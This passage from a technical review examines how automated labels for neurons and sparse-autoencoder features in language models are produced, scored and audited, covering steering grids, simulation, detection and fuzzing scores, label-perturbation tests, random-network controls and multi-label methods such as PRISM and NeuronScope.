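Testing a feature's effect at only one strength can give a misleading result. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) examined a feature labeled "AI self-disclaimer" in Qwen3-1.7B, a small chat model. The label came from answers that strongly activated the feature, many of which began by stating that the model has no personal thoughts or emotions.

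The researchers asked the model eight questions about itself, such as "Are you sentient?", and generated 12 answers to each at five steering strengths. Positive strengths amplify the feature, negative strengths suppress it, and a strength of 0 leaves the model unchanged. If the label described the feature's effect, amplifying the feature should not make disclaimers less common. They also counted how many answers were intact, meaning they had no repeated five-word sequence and a reasonably varied vocabulary.

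| Steering strength | −1000 | −500 | 0 | +500 | +1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with a disclaimer | 3% | 73% | 88% | 34% | 0% |
| Intact answers | 29% | 90% | 93% | 13% | 0% |

At strength +500, a contemplative voice replaced many of the disclaimers. In one answer, the model described itself as "deep in contemplation and introspection". Words typical of introspection rose from 0.62 to 15.2 per 100 words. But only 12 of the 96 answers were intact, compared with 89 at strength 0, and most began repeating their own phrases. The usual automatic check flagged none of the 96 because it detects only very short answers and single words or characters repeated in a row.

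The clearest example comes from another model, Gemma 2 2B. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen suppressed a feature labelled as a self-disclaimer with a comparison to humans, using a strength of −200. The share of answers in which the model spoke as "we" rose from 6% to 100%, while the share with disclaimers fell from 97% to 61%, and 89% of answers were intact. The researchers describe this as one voice replacing another, but many answers must have had both, since all of them used "we" and 61% still contained a disclaimer. The label seems to correctly predict the fall in disclaimers, but not the rise in "we".

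Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen looked for more cases by screening the 50 Qwen features that best distinguished introspective answers from other text, using 12,000 new generations. Their rule flagged one feature, whose steered answers were strings of repeated words and punctuation. They also had language models review the ten coherent-looking cases with the largest vocabulary shifts, and the models concluded in every review that the text had broken down.

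This does not show that such cases are rare. At the strengths needed to change Qwen's style, its text was already breaking down, so there was little chance of finding a clean example. The rule would also have missed the self-disclaimer feature that prompted the search, because it required a feature's typical words to become less common, and in that case they became more common. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen therefore give no estimate of how often labels are incomplete in this way.

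A further check raises doubts about the original Qwen label. Two separate runs of Claude Opus 4.7 read the four answers with the highest activations without seeing that label. Neither run called the feature a self-disclaimer, although half of the answers opened with one. One described it as "introspective self-reflection on personal thoughts, growth, and purpose", and the other gave a very similar description. A feature with that label would be much more likely to produce a contemplative voice. The original label may therefore have described the inputs poorly, rather than describing them accurately but missing an effect. It also came from the researchers' own collection of answers, so the result does not directly test labels in a public database.

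Steering one feature at a time can also miss effects that appear only in combination, because other features may compensate. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found that suppressing any one of three Qwen features at −500 left recipes and other everyday instructions intact. When they suppressed all three together, 7 of 72 answers contained invented codes in place of content, such as "Vc. 100+" in a soup recipe. Some of this difference comes from force alone, since suppressing three features changes the model more, but five other sets of three, suppressed with the same total force, produced no such answers in 360 attempts.

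### Whether the describer saw the contrary evidence

An audit can show that a neuron's activations contradict its label, but not that the model that wrote the label ignored those activations. Huang and colleagues searched for new test strings after the labels had been written, so GPT-4 may not have seen those strings. For the "days of the week" neuron, precision and recall would be the same whether GPT-4 never received a phrase such as "on Google", misread the neuron's activation on it, or disregarded that activation.

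Researchers could narrow down why each label failed by recovering the excerpts behind it. GPT-4 received the activation of every token, including the zeros, so some prompts may have contained contrary evidence that nobody has looked for. For example, a weekday with an activation of zero or a high activation on "Google" would count against the label "days of the week". Labels whose excerpts contain no contrary evidence cannot be the result of ignoring it. For the other labels, a fresh copy of the model could judge whether the label fits the excerpts, which would help show whether the evidence was too hard to interpret.

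The blind relabelling of the Qwen feature comes closest to such a check, because the four answers the new describers saw are known. It shows that the same kind of evidence can lead to different labels. It doesn't show why the original describer chose "AI self-disclaimer", since there is no record of an earlier guess or of how the describer interpreted the answers that didn't fit.

None of these audits covers labels from agents that choose their own experiments. The experiment log for such an agent would record which activations the agent received and when. An auditor could find every result that contradicts the final label and check whether the agent then ran another test, changed its hypothesis or carried on as before.

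## What simulation scores measure and what they miss

Huang and colleagues audited only labels with simulation scores of at least 0.8, and on average more than a third of the strings that fitted a label still failed to activate its neuron. A label can score well and still do poorly in the audit because the two methods test it on different text and count different mistakes. This matters for confirmation bias because researchers use scores to decide whether a label is good enough, so a high score on a wrong label gives them a reason to stop investigating.

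### From a label to a score

Someone who knows what a unit responds to should be able to predict its activations. Simulation scoring turns this idea into a test:

1. Choose text excerpts that the describing model has not seen, and record the unit's real activation at every token.
2. Give the label and the excerpts, without the activations, to a second language model, the simulator.
3. Have the simulator predict an activation for each token.
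4. Calculate the correlation between the predicted and the real values.

If *aᵢ* is the real activation at token *i*, *sᵢ* is the predicted one, and *ā* and *s̄* are their averages, the score is

*r* = Σ(*aᵢ* − *ā*)(*sᵢ* − *s̄*) / √[Σ(*aᵢ* − *ā*)² × Σ(*sᵢ* − *s̄*)²]

A score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall in exact proportion to the real values, and 0 means the two have no linear relation. The scale of the predictions does not affect the score, so a simulator that predicts 5 wherever the unit's activation is 10, and 0 wherever it is 0, still scores 1.

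A correlation doesn't reveal whether the errors matter to the network. Atkinson and Feucht describe a more direct measure from the same OpenAI project, called ablation scoring. It puts the simulated activations into the network in place of the real ones and measures how far the network's predictions of the next token move:

ablation score = 1 − (change from using simulated activations) / (change from using the unit's average activation)

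This measure is expensive to compute. OpenAI mostly used the correlation, which it had found to be a reasonable proxy.

The score also depends on which excerpts go into step 1. Random text is closest to the unit's ordinary behaviour, but a small sample may contain no activations. Top-activating excerpts avoid this problem but test the label only where the unit is strongest. Researchers usually compromise with a "top-and-random" mix. According to Huang and colleagues, OpenAI calculated each GPT-2 XL neuron's score from ten excerpts, five with top activations and five chosen at random.

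Atkinson and Feucht give a second reason for the mix. A polysemantic neuron may have no simple label that fits everything it does. OpenAI wanted to know how well its method would work if researchers had already solved that problem. The mix therefore partly intentionally reduces the penalty for missing a second meaning.

### OpenAI's results in 2023

Few of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL got labels with high scores. OpenAI counted about 0.3% of the labels as scoring at least 0.8, while Huang and colleagues counted about 0.6%. The Alignment Forum post *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* reports that the labels for 5,203 neurons, or 1.7%, captured more than half the variance in the neurons' activations. If the share of variance is the square of the correlation, as it usually is, these labels scored above about 0.71.

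Typical scores were far lower. Atkinson and Feucht report an average of 0.147 for the neurons in layer 10. Lee and colleagues sampled neurons from all 48 layers and had GPT-4 label them in OpenAI's original format. Those labels scored 0.12 on average with a weaker simulator.

Scores were lower in deeper layers, and most of the 1,000 best-scoring neurons were in early layers. Scores also fell steeply as OpenAI applied the method to larger networks. OpenAI thought this might be because later layers are harder to explain. Scores rose slowly as the models writing the descriptions became more capable. Larger simulators also did better, though people simulated neurons better than any of them. These results are for models from 2023. A low score could have come from a bad label, a poor simulator or a neuron that no short phrase describes.

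OpenAI also tried changing the unit to suit the label. It took a random direction in layer 10 (a weighted combination of neurons), had a model label it, and adjusted the direction so that its activations better matched the simulator's predictions. After several rounds of labelling and adjusting, the average score was 0.718. This was a legitimate way to search for units that are easier to explain, but the score is weaker evidence for a label when the unit was chosen to raise it.

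### The score of the two-meaning unit

The made-up unit with two meanings shows how the choice of text changes the score. In a million tokens, it activates at 10 on 1,000 tokens with meaning A and at 5 on 3,000 tokens with meaning B, and it is silent on the rest. Suppose the label is "A", and the simulator follows it perfectly, predicting 10 on every A token and 0 elsewhere. Over all million tokens:

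- The average real activation is (1,000 × 10 + 3,000 × 5) / 1,000,000 = 0.025, and the average prediction is 0.01.
- The variance of the real activations is (1,000 × 10² + 3,000 × 5²) / 1,000,000 − 0.025² ≈ 0.1744.
- The variance of the predictions is 1,000 × 10² / 1,000,000 − 0.01² = 0.0999.
- The covariance is 1,000 × 10 × 10 / 1,000,000 − 0.025 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0998.

The score is 0.0998 / √(0.1744 × 0.0999) ≈ 0.76. The label misses three quarters of the tokens that activate the unit, but correlation uses squared values, which give large activations more weight. The A tokens contribute 100,000 of the 175,000 total squared activation, or 57%, and the square root of 0.57 is about 0.76.

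Suppose the score is computed on a top-and-random mix of ten excerpts, each 64 tokens long. The five top excerpts each contain one A token, and none of the ten contains B. With the label "A", the simulator gets every prediction right, and the score is 1. The fuller label "A or B" would also score 1, so the score on this sample can't distinguish the two labels. Over the whole million tokens, "A" scores 0.76, while "A or B" would score about 0.94 even if the simulator wrongly predicted 10 for every B token.

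Luck plays only a small part in this. If B tokens are scattered evenly, 640 tokens will contain about two of them. With five A tokens and two B tokens in the sample, the explanation "A" still scores 0.95, because the top excerpts supply so much of the squared activation that a couple of weaker exceptions barely lower the score.

Random text alone would remove that advantage, but ten random excerpts would contain no A token about 53% of the time. The simulator would then predict zero throughout, and the formula would divide by zero. A fair score from random text needs a much larger sample, which costs more. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) reports much lower scores for real features on random text than on the mix.

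For someone who cares mainly about strong activations, 0.76 may be a fair score for "A". The score of 1 misleads anyone who takes it as evidence that the unit has no other meaning. The top half of the sample comes from the same range of activations that suggested the label, so it mostly tests the label where the label is most likely to be right.

### Credit for labels that are too broad

The mix also does little to penalise a label that covers too much. Huang and colleagues imagine a neuron that activates only on "2000" but has the label "year 2000 and 2001". Half of what the label covers is wrong, but this can lower the score only if "2001" appears in the sample. Otherwise the label can get a perfect score. If one excerpt in a thousand contains "2001", the chance that at least one of the five random excerpts does is 1 − 0.999⁵, or about 0.5%.

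EleutherAI similarly argues that simulation scoring is "biased toward recall", which favours broad labels. Its example is a feature that activates on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The label "the word 'stop'" covers every activating case (high recall) but also many others (low precision). The narrower label "'stop' after 'don't'" excludes those other cases but misses "stop" after "won't" (low recall).

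The broad label's gain depends on the text. Suppose a million tokens contain 100 cases of "stop" that activate the feature at 10 and 900 that don't activate it. Over all million tokens, the broad label scores only about 0.32, because nine out of ten of its positive predictions are wrong. But five random excerpts of 64 tokens contain none of the 900 about 75% of the time. If the top excerpts contain none either, the label scores 1. The bias comes from the mix of top and random excerpts, since the label's correlation is low once the sample is large enough.

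The mix rewards recall of only the strongest activations, so a label that is both too broad and too narrow, like "days of the week", can still score well.

### Detection and fuzzing

*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* proposes tests that need less compute than simulation and treat a label as a yes-or-no classifier. It argues that a typical SAE feature is inactive in more than 99.99% of contexts, so predicting whether it activates matters more than predicting how strongly.

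In *detection*, the scoring model reads the label and whole passages, then picks out the passages that activate the feature, without having to identify the token responsible. Each answer is short, so researchers can include passages from a wider range of activation strengths.

In *fuzzing*, some tokens in each passage are marked, and the scoring model judges whether the marked tokens are the ones that activate the feature. Neuronpedia offers a version that takes activating passages from different parts of the activation range and marks random tokens in the wrong examples. Fuzzing is closer to simulation than detection is, and its scores correlate better with simulation scores.

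Fuzzing and detection are most useful together. A label that names the right word but not the right context can score well in fuzzing, which only requires separating that word from random ones, but worse in detection, where the same word may appear in passages that don't activate the neuron or feature.

Sampling across the range greatly changes the score for the two-meaning unit. Suppose a detection test uses ten silent passages and ten activating ones, drawn evenly from all 4,000 tokens that activate the unit. On average, only 2.5 of the activating passages contain A. The scoring model gets those and the ten silent passages right, so its accuracy is 12.5 out of 20, or 0.63. Guessing would score 0.5, so the label does poorly on this test even though it can get a perfect simulation score.

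*Sparse Transformer* (2026) uses the same ten-and-ten design but draws activating examples in proportion to their activation strength. This sampling would raise the expected number of A passages to four and the accuracy to 0.70.

Neither test is good at catching labels that are too broad, because random silent passages rarely contain text that the label wrongly covers. For the label "the word 'stop'", ten silent passages of 32 tokens would contain no misleading "stop" about three-quarters of the time. To expose the error reliably, the passages would have to include near misses, such as "stop" at the end of "bus stop".

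Scores with the same name can also measure different things. *Sparse Transformer* reports the share of correct answers, while *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) uses a ranking measure for detection. Its simulation method also predicts one activation for a whole text, whereas OpenAI's predicts one for each token. The paper's subtitle attributes most of the variance in such scores to pipeline choices.

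### Altering the labels on purpose

One way to test a score is to damage a correct label and see whether the score falls. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) did this for 18 measures in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*. They first showed that most published evaluations make the same comparison, between the unit's activation on each input and whether the label's concept is present in that input.

The *Missing Labels Test* removes the concept label from a random half of the inputs that have it, which imitates an explanation that is too narrow. The *Extra Labels Test* adds the concept label to random inputs until twice as many have it, which imitates an explanation that is too broad. A measure passed a test if changing the labels lowered its score by more than 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, for over 90% of units. This had to hold both for real units in image and language models and for idealised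 units whose activations matched a concept perfectly.

Five measures passed. The table shows how often the score fell for real units, for two of those five and some of the others:

| Measure | Related use | Concept removed | Concept added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation, uniform sample | simulation on random inputs | 99% | 100% |
| Correlation, top-and-random | OpenAI's scores | 88% | 60% |
| F1 | the GPT-2 XL audit | 94% | 100% |
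| Balanced accuracy | detection with equal groups | 99% | 54% |
| Recall | people checking top examples | 99% | 0% |
| Difference in average activation | MAIA's test | 60% | 99% |

Changing only the sample made correlation fail. Balanced accuracy, the average of a label's accuracy on active and silent inputs, fails because most concepts are rare. In the "stop" example, the broad label is right about all 100 activating tokens and about 99.91% of the silent ones. Its balanced accuracy is 0.9995, compared with 1 for a perfect label, even though 90% of its positive predictions are wrong. Oikarinen and colleagues found that every measure except recall could detect the added labels on units active for more than 10% of inputs.

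The failure in the last row matters for agents because a test like MAIA's tends to favour labels that are too specific. It is therefore a weak check on an agent that settles on one underwater scene as its label.

A scoring method could also pass the Missing Labels Test and still give the label "A" a perfect score. Oikarinen and colleagues count a label that gives only one of a polysemantic unit's meanings as a case of missing labels. But their test removes the concept from a random half of the inputs, including some with the strongest activations, where the top-and-random mix can detect the loss. The label "A" omits only weaker activations, which the mix can miss.

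The score also depends on how "top" is defined. Oikarinen and colleagues drew their top inputs from the highest 0.2%, which for the two-meaning unit would be all 1,000 A tokens and 1,000 of the B tokens. The explanation "A" would score about 0.87 on a mix of 25 such tokens and 25 silent ones. That is still higher than the full text would justify, but the B tokens would affect the result.

A second experiment used units with known functions, such as the output neurons of image classifiers, to check how consistently each measure scored correct labels above incorrect ones. On a scale where 1 is perfect and random guessing is close to 0, ordinary correlation got 0.88 and the top-and-random version got 0.66, so a score with such faults can still be quite informative.

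A follow-up from the same group at CVPR 2026 used crowd workers to score labels on images beyond the top activations. To handle the rarity problem, it sampled informative images more often than chance and gave them less weight in the calculation. With 180 images per neuron, this cut the error in the estimated correlation about sevenfold for the neurons whose concepts were easiest to detect.

MAIA's labels did poorly on 100 random neurons from each of two image models, with an average correlation of 0.11, compared with 0.15 for CLIP-Dissect, which runs no experiments. Crowd workers may favour simple labels over the very specific ones MAIA is instructed to write. Even so, the comparison provides no evidence that MAIA's experiments produced better descriptions of the whole activation range, and its developers' own test could not have shown that they did.

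### The model that does the scoring

Every automated score also depends on how the scoring model reads the label, especially when the wording is vague.

Lee and colleagues used a GPT-3.5 model as their simulator because OpenAI's service didn't provide the token probabilities they needed from GPT-4. They selected neurons whose published labels had scored above 0.35 and had GPT-4 label those neurons again in OpenAI's original format. The new labels scored 0.23 on average. The weaker simulator probably explains part of the drop. OpenAI had also refined its published labels in extra steps, and some neurons may have passed 0.35 by luck.

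On these neurons, the simulator also disagreed with people about which describing model was better:

| Describing model and format | Average human rating (1 to 5) | Simulation score with GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, original | 3.49 | 0.242 |
| GPT-4, original | 4.37 | 0.228 |
| GPT-3.5, simpler | 4.31 | 0.293 |
| GPT-4, simpler | 4.40 | 0.225 |

People rated GPT-4's labels much higher than GPT-3.5's in the original format and slightly higher in the simpler one. With GPT-3.5 as the simulator, GPT-3.5's labels scored higher in both formats, perhaps because labels from the same family of models were easier for it to use. However, the two models labelled different samples of neurons, and on neurons chosen at random, GPT-4's labels scored about the same or higher. The human raters also judged each label by the neuron's activations on a public website, so they may have missed errors elsewhere.

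If the same model writes and scores a label, the same misunderstanding can affect both stages. Suppose a describer writes "formal language" for a feature that responds to legal contracts, and the simulator, given that label, predicts activation mainly on contracts. The score will be high, although a person reading the label might expect the feature to respond to wedding invitations. Using one model for both stages is common. OpenAI used GPT-4 for both, and *Sparse Transformer* uses GPT-4o mini. OpenAI checked whether labels were working as a private code between models and found that people also preferred the higher-scoring labels. This makes a private code unlikely, but smaller misunderstandings are still possible.

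*Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024) introduced simulation for image models. Its simulator was SigLIP, a model that judges how well a text fits an image. In the CVPR study, labels made with SigLIP's help scored about 0.02 higher than CLIP-Dissect's when the scores relied on human ratings alone. The lead grew to about 0.07 when SigLIP's judgements helped to interpret the ratings. SigLIP may have biased the scores towards labels that matched its own judgements, or it may have corrected careless ratings and revealed a real advantage.

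A high simulation score is weaker support for an explanation than it appears when the simulator is the same model that wrote the explanation, or a closely related one. This isn't confirmation bias in the simulator, because it made no earlier guess.

### Features of untrained networks

A score can also be high when the label is correct but the unit is of little interest. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on networks that had learned nothing. They used the Pythia family of language models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and compared several versions of each:

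- the normal trained model
- versions with some or all of the weights replaced by random numbers
- the model as it was before its first training step
- a control in which every token's input was fresh random noise, so that even the same word looked different each time

For each autoencoder, Llama 3.1 70B labelled 100 random features and then scored the labels by fuzzing. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped across the layers, while the control stayed near chance. The gap between the two versions was wider in the smallest models, and earlier work on a one-layer model had found scores that distinguished the two.

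The labels for random networks may have been correct. A random network still processes the same word consistently, so an autoencoder can find a feature that activates on that word and little else. For such a feature, "the word 'Tuesday'" could be a true and complete label. Heap and colleagues found evidence for this by measuring how widely each feature's strongest activations were spread over different tokens. In trained models, the spread increased in later layers, as expected if features became more abstract. In the randomised models, the strongest activations tended to fall on one or a few tokens, and the spread did not grow with depth.

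A high average simulation score shows that the features are easy to describe, but not that the network learned them or uses them for anything. A researcher who expects to find learned concepts could easily mistake a high score for confirmation. Heap and colleagues still regard the scores as useful, but recommend routinely running the same pipeline on a randomised network for comparison.

### What the scores are still good for

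The main argument for automated scores is that nobody can read the evidence for hundreds of thousands of labels. A rough score for each label helps researchers find the worst ones and compare methods. These comparisons can still be valid when the scores have faults, if the faults affect every method alike. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, scores were lower on random text, but the autoencoder's features still scored higher than the alternatives, especially in early layers.

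Researchers still use scores this way. *Sparse Transformer* reports an average detection accuracy of 0.866 for 100 neurons in a language model designed to have few neurons active at once. An ordinary dense model scored 0.565, barely better than guessing, and a dense model of the same width scored 0.667. Gaps this large are unlikely to come from which neurons were sampled, so they are good evidence that the sparse model's neurons are easier to describe. Heap and colleagues' result is a reason not to infer more than that.

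A simulation score is less reliable for deciding whether to trust a single label. Among the 300 high-scoring labels in the GPT-2 XL audit, the correlation between the score and F1 was −0.1, so labels with higher scores were not more accurate. But all 300 had scored between 0.8 and 1, and even a good measure can look uninformative over such a narrow range. The score may still predict accuracy over its full range, and an audit that included labels with low and medium scores would test this.

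OpenAI made fairly modest claims, warning in its announcement that even high-scoring explanations might do very poorly on text unlike the text it had used, and that most of the neurons with good scores were not very interesting. It defined a score of 0.8 to mean that, according to GPT-4, a label accounted for most of the neuron's "top-activating behavior". By that standard, the high score for the label "A" is justified, because the unit's top examples contain only A.

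## Studies that found further meanings in labelled units

Simulation scores rarely reveal a weaker second meaning, so some researchers have re-examined labelled units using more of the text that activates them. They usually gave a unit several labels where others had given it one. An extra label may describe a separate concept, or the same concept in a different setting. Even if the second meaning is real, the first describer may not have been given the evidence for it.

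### One neuron, several datasets

BERT, a 2018 language model from Google, turns each sentence into a list of 768 numbers. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) treated each number as the activation of one neuron. For a given neuron, they took the ten sentences with the highest activations and asked what the sentences had in common.

The sentences that most strongly activated neuron 221 differed by source. Those from the website Quora were questions about the meaning of songs, such as Eric Clapton's "Angel". Those from Wikipedia began with a date and reported an event, and those from novels described someone taking an object out of a coat, pocket or briefcase. Someone who had seen only the Quora questions could reasonably have labelled the neuron "questions about song meanings".

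To find out how common this was, the researchers used 624,712 sentences from four datasets. Two annotators looked for a pattern in each set of ten sentences. They knew which dataset the sentences came from, but not whether they were top examples or a random selection. Some of the top examples belonged to random directions (mixtures of neurons) instead of single neurons.

| Source of the ten sentences | Sets | Both found a pattern | Neither did | They disagreed |
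|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 25 | 80% | 12% | 8% |
| Random directions | 33 | 82% | 0% | 18% |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% | 48% | 38% |

The paper reports 25 neurons, but the counts for the four datasets also add up to 25, so these may be 25 sets of sentences from fewer neurons, possibly as few as eight. The annotators found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across the datasets.

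The random directions, which are arbitrary mixtures of neurons, produced patterns as often as the neurons did, so a clear pattern in the top examples is weak evidence that a neuron represents a concept. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the patterns mainly to BERT placing similar sentences close together. The sentences furthest along any direction therefore tend to be neighbours and to share a subject. Each dataset occupies its own region, so the neighbours differ between datasets.

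A few unusual sentences also appeared in the top ten for many neurons. One question about a Dr. Dre lyric did so for 56 neurons, and the most unusual 1% of Quora questions filled 48% of all top-ten places. The effect persisted when the researchers left those questions out.

Some of the 2.5 patterns may not be separate concepts. A neuron that responds to quotation marks could seem to respond to song titles on Quora and to dialogue in novels. The annotators also differed in how readily they found patterns. One recorded 23 patterns in 40 directions, while another recorded 40 in 25. Some behaviour was consistent across datasets but could not be seen in ten sentences. For about 1.6% of pairings of a neuron and a common word, the word became steadily more or steadily less frequent as activation rose in all four datasets, which would almost never happen by chance.

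In this study, evidence was withheld from the human annotators rather than ignored by them, because each set they labelled contained sentences from only one dataset. Pooling the datasets would not have fully solved the problem. The ranges of the top ten activations from pairs of datasets overlapped in only 38% of cases. In the rest, every top sentence from one dataset activated the neuron more strongly than every top sentence from the other, so a top-ten list from the combined text would contain only the stronger pattern.

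### Labelling clusters of text

Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM*, designed a method that gives every unit several labels. PRISM works like this:

1. Run excerpts of 512 tokens from C4, a large collection of web text, through the model and average the unit's activation over each excerpt.
2. Take 1,000 excerpts spread evenly across the top 1% of those averages.
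3. Use a separate model to represent the content of each excerpt as a list of numbers, and sort the excerpts into five clusters with similar content.
4. Give Gemini 1.5 Pro the 20 most strongly activating excerpts from each cluster, with the most active tokens marked, and ask for a short label.

A weaker meaning can get its own 20 examples this way, as long as it has its own cluster. In the made-up unit with meanings A and B, the top 1% of tokens includes every case of B.

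PRISM always produces five labels for each unit and measures how similar they are, treating low similarity as a sign that the unit is polysemantic. It doesn't count meanings, so it gives no figure for how often units have more than one. SAE features from Gemma 2 had the most similar labels, and there was no consistent trend with depth in any of the models.

In Llama 3.1 8B, labels given to the same neuron were often about as different from one another as labels taken from unrelated neurons. Kopf and colleagues take this to mean that the labels are more diverse than in other models. But wrong labels would also differ from one another, and on average the labels for these neurons barely predicted their activations.

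To score a label, the researchers had Gemini write ten texts that included the concept and compared them with 1,000 random texts. The score is the probability that one of the ten activates the unit more than a random text does, so 0.5 is chance. They tested about 60 units per model. The table compares PRISM with the best of the single-label methods that Kopf and colleagues tried on each model:

| Units | Best single-label method | PRISM, average of five labels | PRISM, best of five labels |
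|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL neurons | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.85 |
| Llama 3.1 8B neurons | 0.59 | 0.52 | 0.71 |
| GPT-2 Small features | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Gemma 2 features | 0.62 | 0.43 | 0.54 |

PRISM's best label did much better than a single label on neurons, but no better on SAE features. Its average label was no better on either. The best-of-five figure has an obvious advantage, since five attempts are more likely than one to include a lucky success. Further experiments on the GPT-2 XL neurons show how large that advantage is:

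| Labels per neuron | Best label | Average label |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Three | 0.82 | 0.69 |
| Five | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| Ten | 0.88 | 0.61 |
| Five, written from random text in random groups | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Five, borrowed from other neurons | 0.65 | 0.52 |

The best of five labels from other neurons scores 0.65, about the same as OpenAI's single label for the right neuron. The fair comparison is between 0.85 and 0.65, because each is the best score from five labels. That gap is large enough to show that PRISM's labels contain real information about the neurons. It doesn't show that the neurons have several meanings, because one good label out of five would be enough to produce the gap.

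Some of PRISM's lead over OpenAI's labels also has nothing to do with the number of labels. With a single label per neuron, PRISM still scored 0.75 against OpenAI's 0.64, perhaps because it used a newer describing model or longer texts. (With 60 neurons, a gap of that size could also be chance.)

Kopf and colleagues also used a cruder measure, which shows the problem with five attempts more clearly. They counted how often the ten texts for a label had a higher average activation than the random texts. For Llama neurons, 51% of the individual labels passed this test, and 82% of the neurons had at least one label that did. If each of a neuron's five labels had an independent 50% chance of passing, about 97% of neurons would have at least one that passed.

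PRISM found little in the lower part of the activation range. When the researchers built labels from excerpts in the bottom three quarters of activations, the best of five scored between 0.69 and 0.74, not far above the 0.68 for random text. These low scores may reflect the test more than the units, because a label scores well only if its texts activate the unit more than random ones do, and a label can correctly describe weakly activating text without meeting that condition.

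For eight units, seven students from two universities then labelled the same clusters by hand and rated how similar their own labels were, from 0 to 1. Their ratings broadly agreed with PRISM's measure. A student rated the labels for one GPT-2 XL neuron 0.40, and PRISM's score was 0.38. Students rated the labels for two Gemma 2 features 0.80 and 0.90, and PRISM's scores also showed high similarity. For one of these features, all five labels were about time and differed only in context, so the five clusters reflected one concept.

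The students received texts that PRISM had already sorted, so their agreement is evidence for the labels but not for the sorting. If a clustering method separates texts about cooking, law and football, people will give each group a different label whether or not the unit responds to those subjects.

PRISM also selects its evidence differently from OpenAI's pipeline, which ranked short excerpts by their highest single activation. PRISM ranks 512-token excerpts by their average activation. An excerpt with one activation of 10 and zeros elsewhere averages 0.02, while one with 51 activations of 0.5 and zeros elsewhere averages 0.05. PRISM therefore ranks the second excerpt higher, whereas OpenAI's method would rank it far below the first. If PRISM finds a further meaning in a GPT-2 XL neuron, the earlier pipeline most likely did not give GPT-4 the relevant text. The study does not show that GPT-4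 saw that text and disregarded it.

### Splitting a label into parts

Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *NeuronScope*, cluster descriptions instead of texts. Their system passes each neuron through four steps, which they assign to separate "agents":

1. GPT-4o reads texts that strongly activate the neuron and writes broad hypotheses that keep every plausible cue.
2. GPT-4o splits these into single conditions, each a sentence beginning "This neuron activates when" or similar words.
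3. A clustering program groups conditions with similar wording or meaning, and one condition represents each group.
4. GPT-4o rewrites each representative for up to five rounds, with eight candidates per round. A simulator scores the candidates, and the system keeps the best.

Refinement gives the system feedback from real activations, but the system never composes an input to test a hypothesis, as MAIA does.

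NeuronScope found an average of 4.5 to 5.5 meanings per neuron in four layers of Llama 3.1 8B, and 2.2 to 2.5 in Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3 4B. These figures cover only the 200 most frequently active neurons in each layer. These neurons probably respond to a wider range of text than most, so the averages don't show how common polysemantic neurons are. Liu and colleagues don't report how many neurons had only one meaning.

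The number of meanings depends heavily on how GPT-4o words its hypotheses, because two similar conditions are enough to form a group. In the paper's running example, three hypotheses became at least 16 conditions and then six meanings. Four of the six overlap a good deal: the "#" that begins a Python comment, the start of a comment line, faulty code and unfinished code.

Another of the six mentions empty or oddly placed double curly brackets. The system appears to use such brackets to mark activating tokens for GPT-4o, so this meaning very probably describes the system's own markings. The final six also omit one of the original hypotheses, that the neuron responds to words such as "Calculate" and "Compute", although the paper doesn't mention any activation that contradicted it.

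Refinement raised the average simulation score by about 0.05 to 0.10 in every layer, for example from 0.453 to 0.508 in layer 5 of Llama. Some of the gain may come from choosing the best of up to 40 wordings, if the same texts were used for the choice and for the final score. The versions with and without refinement both produce several labels, so comparing them can't show that several labels are better than one. The paper compares its labels with single labels only by showing five neurons side by side, without scores.

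The single labels come from the method that Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, developed at the research group Transluce. A describing model receives between 10 and 20 top examples and proposes 25 labels, and the pipeline keeps the one with the highest simulation score. Here are the results for neuron 12085 in layer 5 of Llama, slightly shortened:

| Method | Label |
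|---|---|
| Single label | names of specific US cities, including Corvallis, Fort Collins, Auburn, Rolla, Cookeville, Pullman, Stillwater and Orono, often near a university or a state name |
| NeuronScope, label 1 | the token "Rolla" anywhere in a text |
| NeuronScope, label 2 | towns linked to notable institutions, events or characteristics |
| NeuronScope, label 3 | any town, city or populated place in the world |

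Each of the three labels covers everything in the one before it, because Rolla is a university town and university towns are populated places. All eight cities in the single label have universities, so "American university towns" might describe the neuron better than any of the four labels. The last label could easily be too broad. A few sentences about Paris or Lagos would test this, but the paper doesn't report trying any.

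The old label for this neuron already mentions Rolla by name, so a different neuron from the same comparison is a better candidate for misread evidence. Its single label was about brand names, with "RealEstate", "NewYork", "americanstandard" and "homedepot" as examples. NeuronScope added another meaning, words run together with capital letters, as programmers often write them. "RealEstate" and "NewYork" fit that description at least as well as they fit "brand names", and the first describer must have seen them because it quoted them. But they may have come from company websites, in which case "brand names" was a fair reading. There is also no record of an earlier guess that could have influenced the describer.

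Liu and colleagues generally don't establish whether the first describer was given the evidence behind the labels they added. Both methods take top examples from the same two collections of text, so the examples may overlap substantially, but nobody has compared them. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that they left out weaker activations and that some of the behaviour they wanted to understand depended on those activations.

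Their selection rule could also discard a meaning that the describing model had identified. For one neuron, the scores of five candidate labels ranged from 0.01 for "specific terms related to technical information" to 0.86 for word fragments such as "ab" and "stab". Choosing the higher-scoring label was clearly right. But if a neuron had two meanings and each candidate described one, the rule would still keep only one, so the pipeline would omit a meaning even though the describing model had been given all the evidence.

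### When several clusters mean several concepts

Both methods can split one concept into several. PRISM sorts texts by their content, but a unit may respond to a word or a few letters that occur in texts about anything. One of the features in PRISM's published examples, number 4369 in layer 10 of GPT-2 Small, has these labels, among others:

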